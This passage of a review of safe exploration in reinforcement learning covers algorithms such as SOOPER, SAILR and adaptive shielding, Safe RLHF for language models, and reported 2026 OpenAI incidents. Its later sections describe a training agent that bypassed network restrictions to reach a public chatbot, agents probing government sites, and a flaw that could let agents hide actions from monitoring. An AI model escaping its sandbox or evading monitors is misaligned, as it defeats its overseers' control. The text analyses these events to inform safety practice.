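Liu and colleagues also consider a designer who knows that a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost return, but does not know the policy itself. Their primal-dual algorithm for this case, OptPess-PrimalDual, tightens the limit at first and gradually relaxes it. The tighter limit makes the multiplier rise faster. With high probability, the total violation stays below a constant however long training continues, whereas the known bounds for earlier algorithms grew as √K.

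This guarantee gives people near the robot much less protection. The multiplier starts at zero, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the limit in its initial episodes. Their bound also covers only the weak violation, in which later caution can offset earlier violations. The constant can be very large because the proof allows for the worst possible behaviour until the tightening has shrunk to half the safe policy's margin. For the delivery robot, with a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the tightening takes about 430,000 trips to shrink that far.

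### A model with known error bounds

OptPess-LP counts how often it has tried each action in each state, which is impossible for a robot with a camera. A learned model can instead generalise from situations the robot has seen to similar ones it hasn't. The designer then needs to know how wrong the model might be.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine such a model with a baseline policy in an algorithm called SOOPER. Whenever the learning policy proposes an action, SOOPER checks whether

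cost so far + γ^t × (worst-case cost of taking this action and then following the baseline) < d

Here t is the number of steps since the episode began. If the condition holds, the robot takes the action, and if not, the baseline chooses the action.

Suppose a robot may have five unsafe steps per episode, and ignore discounting:

| Unsafe steps so far | Worst-case further cost | Total | Who chooses the action |
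|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | learning policy |
| 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | learning policy |
| 4 | 1.3 | 5.3 | baseline |

The action in the second row caused one unsafe step, after which the baseline would add at most 0.8 on average. The next proposed action would raise the expected total from 4.8 to 5.3, so the baseline takes over instead. The robot takes an action only if handing over to the baseline afterwards would keep the expected total within the limit.

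Finding the true worst case would require searching through every model that fits the data. SOOPER avoids this search by using its best model and adding a penalty to the cost wherever that model's predictions are uncertain. In practice, it trains several neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ.

The agent learns its policy inside the model, where its mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends when the baseline would have to take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the return the baseline would earn from there. This encourages the agent to avoid a handover whenever it can safely earn more by itself. A bonus for uncertain situations encourages it to collect data that will improve the model.

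Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that SOOPER runs in the real environment is feasible in every episode. The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The random disturbances to the robot's movement are independent and follow the same bell curve at every step.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, and the designer knows the maximum rate at which each can change.
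- The dynamics belong to a known class of functions, with a known bound on their complexity.
- The baseline meets the limit in every environment that the initial model allows. In the real environment, its expected future cost is also no higher than that of the best feasible policy, whichever state it starts from.

The model must also be calibrated, meaning that with high probability the true dynamics lie within its error bounds for every state and action throughout training.

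These conditions are hard to meet. The default cost in Safety Gym, for example, isn't smooth, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. The condition on the baseline in every state probably matters more for return than for safety. A delivery robot whose baseline can't get out of an alley safely will stay out of the alley, even if the best feasible policy goes through it, and a better model won't change that.

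Calibration matters most for safety. If all the networks have been trained only on dry roads, they may predict similar but wrong braking distances on wet ones. SOOPER would then underestimate the uncertainty and hand over too late. Wendl and colleagues report that disagreement between networks was a reliable measure of uncertainty in their experiments, but that doesn't establish the error bounds that the theorem needs.

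The guarantee also applies only to the expected discounted cost. In the second row of the example, a worst-case further cost of 1.8 could mean an 18% chance of ten more unsafe steps, which would bring the robot's total to 13 in a single episode. With γ = 0.99, an accident 500 steps into an episode counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. Wendl and colleagues list stricter, high-probability constraints on particular states as future work.

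SOOPER gives up less return the faster its model improves, because a more certain model leads to fewer handovers. The bound on total regret after N episodes is proportional to Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much the agent can still learn about the dynamics from its data. The bound therefore guarantees that average regret per episode tends to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. Earlier methods often explored without regard to reward before learning the task, so their guarantees covered only the return of the final policy.

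Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks. They trained each baseline policy in an altered version of the environment and then let SOOPER continue from it in the true one. Every competing method started from the same baseline. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit on all five tasks and earned at least about as much reward as any competitor that also stayed within it. Their safety score was the highest cost recorded at any point in training, so it includes the early phase. But each recorded cost was normally an average over 128 episodes, which could hide a bad episode.

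They also used SOOPER to train a real remote-controlled race car, sending it commands 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The baseline came from a physics-based simulator of the car. By the end of training, SOOPER earned roughly twice as much reward as the baseline, and the average cost over five runs stayed within the limit throughout training. This is stronger evidence than another simulation would be, because the real car had delays and disturbances that the simulator didn't reproduce exactly. However, the experiment covered only one task, with a small car and a good simulator.

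### A rule that identifies dangerous actions

A designer may be able to judge how dangerous an action is without a full model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses such judgements in an algorithm called SAILR, which is designed for harm that ends the episode, such as a fall. SAILR is one of the methods that Wendl and colleagues compared with SOOPER.

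SAILR needs a backup policy and an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted probability of harm if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup acts from then on. It blocks an action and lets the backup take over if

Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup) > η

where Q(s, backup) is the risk if the backup acts immediately and η is a threshold. The difference is a cost advantage, and the exact formula behind CPO leads to the guarantee:

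risk with SAILR ≤ estimated risk of the backup + (η + σ) / (1 − γ)

Here σ allows for errors in Q. When η and σ are both zero, the agent is as safe as the backup right from the first episode, whatever actions the learning policy proposes.

SAILR's backup policy only has to be safe from the states where episodes start. In other states, even the backup might have a 30% risk of harm, and a rule that blocked every action with a risk above 10% could block every available action. SAILR instead allows any action that is not much riskier than the backup's.

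The bound is very sensitive to η and σ. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies their sum by 100, so an error of 0.005 in each could raise the permitted risk by 1, which would allow a policy under which harm is certain. Wagener and colleagues set η to 0.08 in one experiment and 0.2 in another. The bound then adds at least 8 and 20, respectively, to a probability, so it guarantees nothing. In a third experiment they set η to 0, which makes the bound informative if the estimate of risk is accurate.

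During training, a blocked action is treated as ending the episode with a penalty. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one that any standard algorithm can handle. The loss of return is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that SAILR would block the best policy, plus any shortfall in solving the new problem. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If there is a 1% probability that SAILR would block the best policy, the intervention could reduce the return by up to 2 points. At 50%, the bound on this reduction is 100 points, the whole return, so it is again uninformative.

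Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with a primal-dual method, a variant of that method that filters actions with a learned safety critic, and CPO. One task used a point robot in a simplified version of the Circle task from the original CPO experiments. In the other, part of HalfCheetah's body had to stay within a range of heights. They report that SAILR had "orders of magnitude fewer safety violations" than the other methods on both tasks, and that its final return on HalfCheetah was comparable to CPO's. The comparison favours SAILR somewhat, because its designers gave it a backup and a way to estimate risk, which CPO and the primal-dual method didn't have.

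Having no violations during protected training is weak evidence that a policy will be safe without the protection. On HalfCheetah, one version of SAILR used a rule that looked one step ahead. It had no violations in training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe once Wagener and colleagues removed the protection. They suspect that the rule blocked every available action in some states, so the agent could do well by collecting reward on its way to such a state and taking the penalty at the end. A version that planned 16 steps ahead produced a policy that was safe without protection.

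Keeping the protection on after training isn't always practical. The version with 16-step planning needed a 64-core server for 24 hours per run, more computing power than a small robot could carry.

Wagener and colleagues also tested the rule with an incorrect model. The point robot's backup policy was to brake. In one test, the model assumed half the robot's true mass, so it predicted twice the true deceleration. At its top speed of 2, the robot needed 2 units of distance to stop, but the model predicted 1. The edge of the safe strip was only 2.5 units from the centre. When the cost was 0 inside the strip and 1 outside, violations accumulated throughout training and the agent's return fell.

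A cost that began to rise half a unit before the edge greatly reduced the number of violations, even though the model was still wrong. By the same braking calculation, half a unit makes up for the error at speeds of up to about 1.4. A safety margin can therefore replace some knowledge of the environment, but the designer still has to know roughly how large the error could be.

Researchers often call this way of filtering actions "shielding". Alshiekh and co-authors (2018) built shields from safety rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about sequences of events, such as "never enter the crossing while the light is red". A correct rule may still not be enough, because enforcing this one also requires knowing that a robot moving at full speed must start braking before it reaches the crossing.

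That knowledge can become out of date if the robot picks up a heavier load or the floor becomes slippery. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, developed a shield that adapts to such changes. It estimates the current dynamics from the robot's recent movements. When the robot is close enough to a hazard that its next action might matter, the shield works as follows:

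- It draws several possible actions from the policy and predicts where each would take the robot.
- It subtracts a margin from each predicted distance to the hazard. The margin depends on how large recent prediction errors were.
- It picks at random among the safest actions that still have some distance left. If there are none, it picks the least dangerous action.

The shield sets its margin by conformal prediction, a statistical method that aims to keep the share of errors larger than the margin at a chosen level δ. Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run proportion of unsafe steps is then at most

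δ + ε(1 − δ)

where ε, between 0 and 1, reflects how often the shield fails to find a safe action. They used δ = 0.02. Even if the shield always finds a safe action, this allows 20 unsafe steps in 1,000, close to Safety Gym's usual limit of 25. If ε is 0.05, it allows 69. The bound also applies to an average over an endless run, so it doesn't limit how much of the harm falls in the early phase.

In simulation, the shield did better than this bound might suggest. Kwon and colleagues trained Point and Car robots on four tasks while varying gravity, mass, friction and other properties between episodes. They combined the shield with a term in the training objective that discourages risky actions. The combination had consistently lower cost rates than six other algorithms, even though those algorithms received the hidden properties as inputs, and it still earned competitive returns. It also balanced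 return and safety well when the properties went beyond the range used in training. The shield ran its full check on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task, and increased the average episode's running time by 5% to 45%.

### Data collected earlier

The adaptive shield must learn to predict the robot's movements before it can protect it. Kwon and colleagues trained the shield's model on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, half as many steps as in the later training run. They collected these data with a policy trained by PPO, which ignores costs. On a real robot, collecting data this way would move much of the danger to the period before the experiment begins, as would taking the random actions used to train the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. Kwon and colleagues list the dependence on earlier data as a limitation of their method.

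The data can be safer if they come from human operators or a controller that already works. Wendl and colleagues tested whether a baseline for SOOPER could come entirely from recorded data. They trained a cautious policy on 2 million recorded steps from a Safety Gym navigation task, making it avoid situations unlike those in the data. This policy stayed within the limit and still earned some reward. Starting from this policy, SOOPER also stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the competing methods.

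SOOPER can fall back on the old policy at any step. A simpler approach uses the old policy only as a starting point and continues with an ordinary constrained algorithm. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* shows that this can work badly. In the simulated BallCircle task, an agent that started from a pretrained policy stayed well below its cost limit but earned little reward, and it eventually did worse than an agent that started with random networks.

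An agent that learns from recorded data can't test its estimates, so it may overrate actions that the data don't contain. To counter this, training algorithms deliberately raise the estimated cost of such actions. Because most of the recorded steps have no cost, the agent learns that familiar actions have zero cost and unfamiliar ones have a high cost, which gives it no incentive to try anything new. The recorded data also don't supply a suitable Lagrange multiplier for the next stage of training.

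Before the agent acts again, the paper's remedy, Marvel, re-estimates the policy's return and cost from the recorded data, without the artificial increase for unfamiliar actions. During the new training, a PID controller adjusts the multiplier quickly. In BallCircle, Marvel kept to the limit and found a policy with a much higher return after relatively few updates, each based on three episodes.

Marvel also has a theorem, but it limits the error in the estimates, not the harm. Each round of re-estimation multiplies the initial error by γ, so with γ = 0.99 less than 1% of it remains after 500 rounds. Any further error depends on how well the data cover the situations the policy encounters. In practice, the new estimates were too optimistic about actions outside the data. Marvel treats this optimism as an advantage because it encourages exploration, whereas SOOPER becomes more cautious where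 it lacks data.

Recorded data from a careful operator make it harder to choose between caution and exploration. If a driver never brakes late, the data don't show what happens after late braking. An agent trained on those data can treat late braking as dangerous and never learn how late it can safely brake, or it can try braking late and risk a crash.

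## Does the problem arise when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model has already learned from a large amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, so it doesn't have to begin with random actions. It can still break a limit on harm during training. How much this matters depends on whether its initial policy keeps within that limit and on what its outputs can affect.

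The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt is the state and the model's response is the action. The reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers train to predict which of two responses people will prefer.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost that also comes from human judgements. People ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. People also labelled each response safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm.

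The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model C. Rankings alone show which response is worse, but not whether either is acceptable, so Dai and colleagues used the safety labels to fix a zero point. They treated each label as a comparison with an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of 0. The estimated probability that a response is harmful is then

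1 / (1 + e^(−C))

This is 50% at C = 0, about 88% at C = 2 and about 12% at C = −2.

Ideally no response would have a cost above 0. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the resulting problem in the standard form, where x is a prompt and y a response:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

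A limit on this average gives less protection than a limit on the robot's average cost. The robot's cost is never negative, so limiting its average also caps the probability of harm. In Safe RLHF, safe responses have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful responses. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which meets a limit of 0 even though one response in ten is harmful.

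Training alternates between updating the language model and updating a Lagrange multiplier, as in other primal-dual methods. Another term discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, much as CPO's trust region does.

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and ran three rounds of labelling and training. From the second round, researchers also attacked the model with prompts designed to produce harmful answers, and added the successful prompts to its training. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In pairwise comparisons, human judges also found the final model more helpful. Its Elo rating from these comparisons rose by 364 points, which on the usual scale means judges would prefer it to the original model about 89% of the time.

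These results are for finished models and don't count the harmful responses that the models wrote during training. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label responses from the model in training, so people read some of the harmful ones. The team reports holding regular in-person meetings to support the workers' mental health.

Safe RLHF also compared its adjustable multiplier with fixed penalty weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 gave worse results than the adjustable multiplier. GPT-4 judged the comparison, so the results depend on one model's preferences. A weight between 2 and 5, which was not tested, might have done better.

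Labelling helpfulness and safety separately had a clearer benefit. Crowdworkers agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. This modestly supports the conjecture of Ray and colleagues that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn. It doesn't favour constraints over penalties, though, since a designer could also use the separate cost model in a fixed penalty.

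Later work extended the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that also take images as input. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method by Chittepu and co-authors that replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates its response.

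### Starting from a competent model

A language model is dangerous at the start of reinforcement learning because it is already competent enough to write a convincing answer to a dangerous question. A model with random weights would produce gibberish, which is mostly harmless.

But language models have an obvious safe baseline policy: refusing every request. Like the delivery robot's long route, this meets the limit but earns little reward. A developer can also start from a model that has learned to refuse only harmful requests. Whether that model is feasible depends on the prompts. It may meet the limit on ordinary questions but exceed it when researchers attack the model.

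The damage also depends on where the output goes. A harmful answer may do no damage if it goes only to an automated grader, much as a mistake in a simulator does little harm. But an agent that can run code or use websites may cause harm before any grader has scored its action. OpenAI therefore uses sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions, for some of its training.

The most dangerous period may therefore come late in training, when the model has learned to use its tools well, just as the simulated ant's came once it could run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reflects this concern by requiring safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

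Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Smaller runs can reveal problems at lower risk, but only if the larger model behaves similarly. They would miss a skill that appears only in the larger run.

### A barrier that applies throughout training

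Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy that the algorithm runs during training to be feasible. Each policy has a harmlessness score that must stay above a threshold, and the margin is the distance between the two. Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, maximises

helpfulness + η × (sum of the logarithms of the margins)

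where η is a small positive constant. The logarithm falls without bound as a margin approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier. In each update, the push away from a limit is proportional to η divided by the margin. With η = 0.1, that factor is 0.1 at a margin of 1, and 10 at a margin of 0.01.

A large enough step could still take the policy past the barrier. ZO-LBPG therefore limits each update so that no margin shrinks by more than half. A policy with a margin of 0.2 has at least 0.1 left after one update and at least 0.05 after two.

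The algorithm has no reward model. Instead, it estimates how to improve the policy by making small random changes to the parameters and having evaluators compare the changed model's responses with the original's. Both models use the same random seed, which reduces noise because their responses are identical until the change leads to a different word. Evaluators also judge whether single responses are harmless. The algorithm estimates the margins from these judgements, then replaces each estimate with a cautious lower one.

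The safety theorem also covers the changed models, because they are policies and people may read what they write. Over T updates, with probability at least 1 − Tδ, every main policy has a margin of at least cη and every changed model has a margin of at least cη/2, where c is a constant and δ is the accepted probability of bad estimates in one update. For a 95% guarantee over 300 updates, δ must be about 0.00017.

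The theorem requires a known starting policy that already meets every limit with some margin. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model could serve as this policy, citing Dai and colleagues. But the fine-tuned model in Safe RLHF gave harmful responses to more than half of the evaluation prompts, so a developer can't assume that a fine-tuned model will meet the limits. The theorem also assumes that small parameter changes have bounded effects, and that when the policy is close to one or more limits, there is always some change that moves it away from all of them at once.

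Even when these assumptions hold, the guaranteed margin can be tiny. At best, the formula for c gives 1/12 with one constraint but only about 1/105,000 with three. The algorithm has to estimate such small margins accurately enough to avoid violating the constraints, which takes many human judgements. One term in the bound on the number of judgements grows with the fifth power of the number of trainable parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies that term by 32.

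Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a language model at a very small scale. They froze Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion parameters, and trained an adapter with 8 parameters. They used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF to simulate the evaluators' judgements. With 256 simulated evaluators per question, 300 updates would take about 157 million judgements, far more than a developer could collect from people.

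In three runs, ZO-LBPG never ran a policy with a negative estimated margin, and its lowest margin after an update was 0.025. A primal-dual method had a negative margin after 43.5% of its updates, and its lowest was −0.51. In a small artificial problem with three constraints, about two thirds of the primal-dual method's policies were infeasible, while none of ZO-LBPG's were.

ZO-LBPG raised the language model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the primal-dual method. The primal-dual method's feasible policies alone averaged 2.86, so a developer who needs only a safe final model could save one of those and get a more helpful model. The barrier is worth the loss in helpfulness when policies can do harm during training, which they could hardly do in this experiment.

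A policy is feasible here if its average cost is acceptable according to a cost model, which can be wrong. In Safe RLHF, the cost models agreed with human safety labels on 85% to 96% of test responses.

### An agent that got past its network restrictions

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the agent was doing a search task and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

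*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes this as OpenAI's second halt in three months, after one in July that followed a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after barring internet access and fixing further flaws that its own agents had found.

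The September incident shows that a model can act on the outside world, and so could do harm, while it is still in training. It happened because the agent was able to look for another way to do its task after its search tool returned irrelevant results. A robot that starts with random movements, by contrast, is dangerous because it has not yet learned to control what it does.

IANS also reports that the existing reward signal correctly penalised the behaviour, but a penalty changes later behaviour and can't undo a connection that the agent has already made. The incident doesn't test how well penalties work, because IANS doesn't give the size of the penalty or how often the agent had received it, and there was no comparison with a different penalty. It doesn't test CMDP methods either, because none of these reports mentions a separate cost with a limit.

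OpenAI already had a safety argument for the system, based on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, so the argument failed, just as a robot's shield fails when the model it relies on is wrong.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases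 for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to the development of AI systems, including training.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures, which cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model:

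- Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, and tune graders to penalise models that exploit their test environment.
- They should attack their own sandboxes with saved versions of models from training, to find weaknesses before an agent does.
- A live monitoring system should alert a person and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm.

Penalising exploitation is a form of reward shaping, so it has the usual weakness that the model may have to misbehave before it learns not to. Sandboxes don't depend on what the model has learned and can restrict it from its first action. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress. These thresholds are conditions for continuing, which differ from a cost limit that the learning algorithm has to satisfy as it updates the policy.

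Monitoring can also respond too late. Under the system that Help Net Security described in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to show that a likely serious breach was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. An automatic pause would shorten this delay, but it works only if the monitor detects the action. The Straits Times reports that in October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

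OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it is less certain then that a model will behave as intended. It now thinks frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access. This reduces the harm an agent can do while learning, but the agent then first encounters the live internet after training, in conditions that a stored copy of it may not reproduce.

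*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that OpenAI went further on 30 November by calling for industry-wide limits on capability, which developers could raise as they demonstrated better safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To set common benchmarks, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity can help show how capable a model is, but two models with the same perplexity could behave very differently once they have tools.
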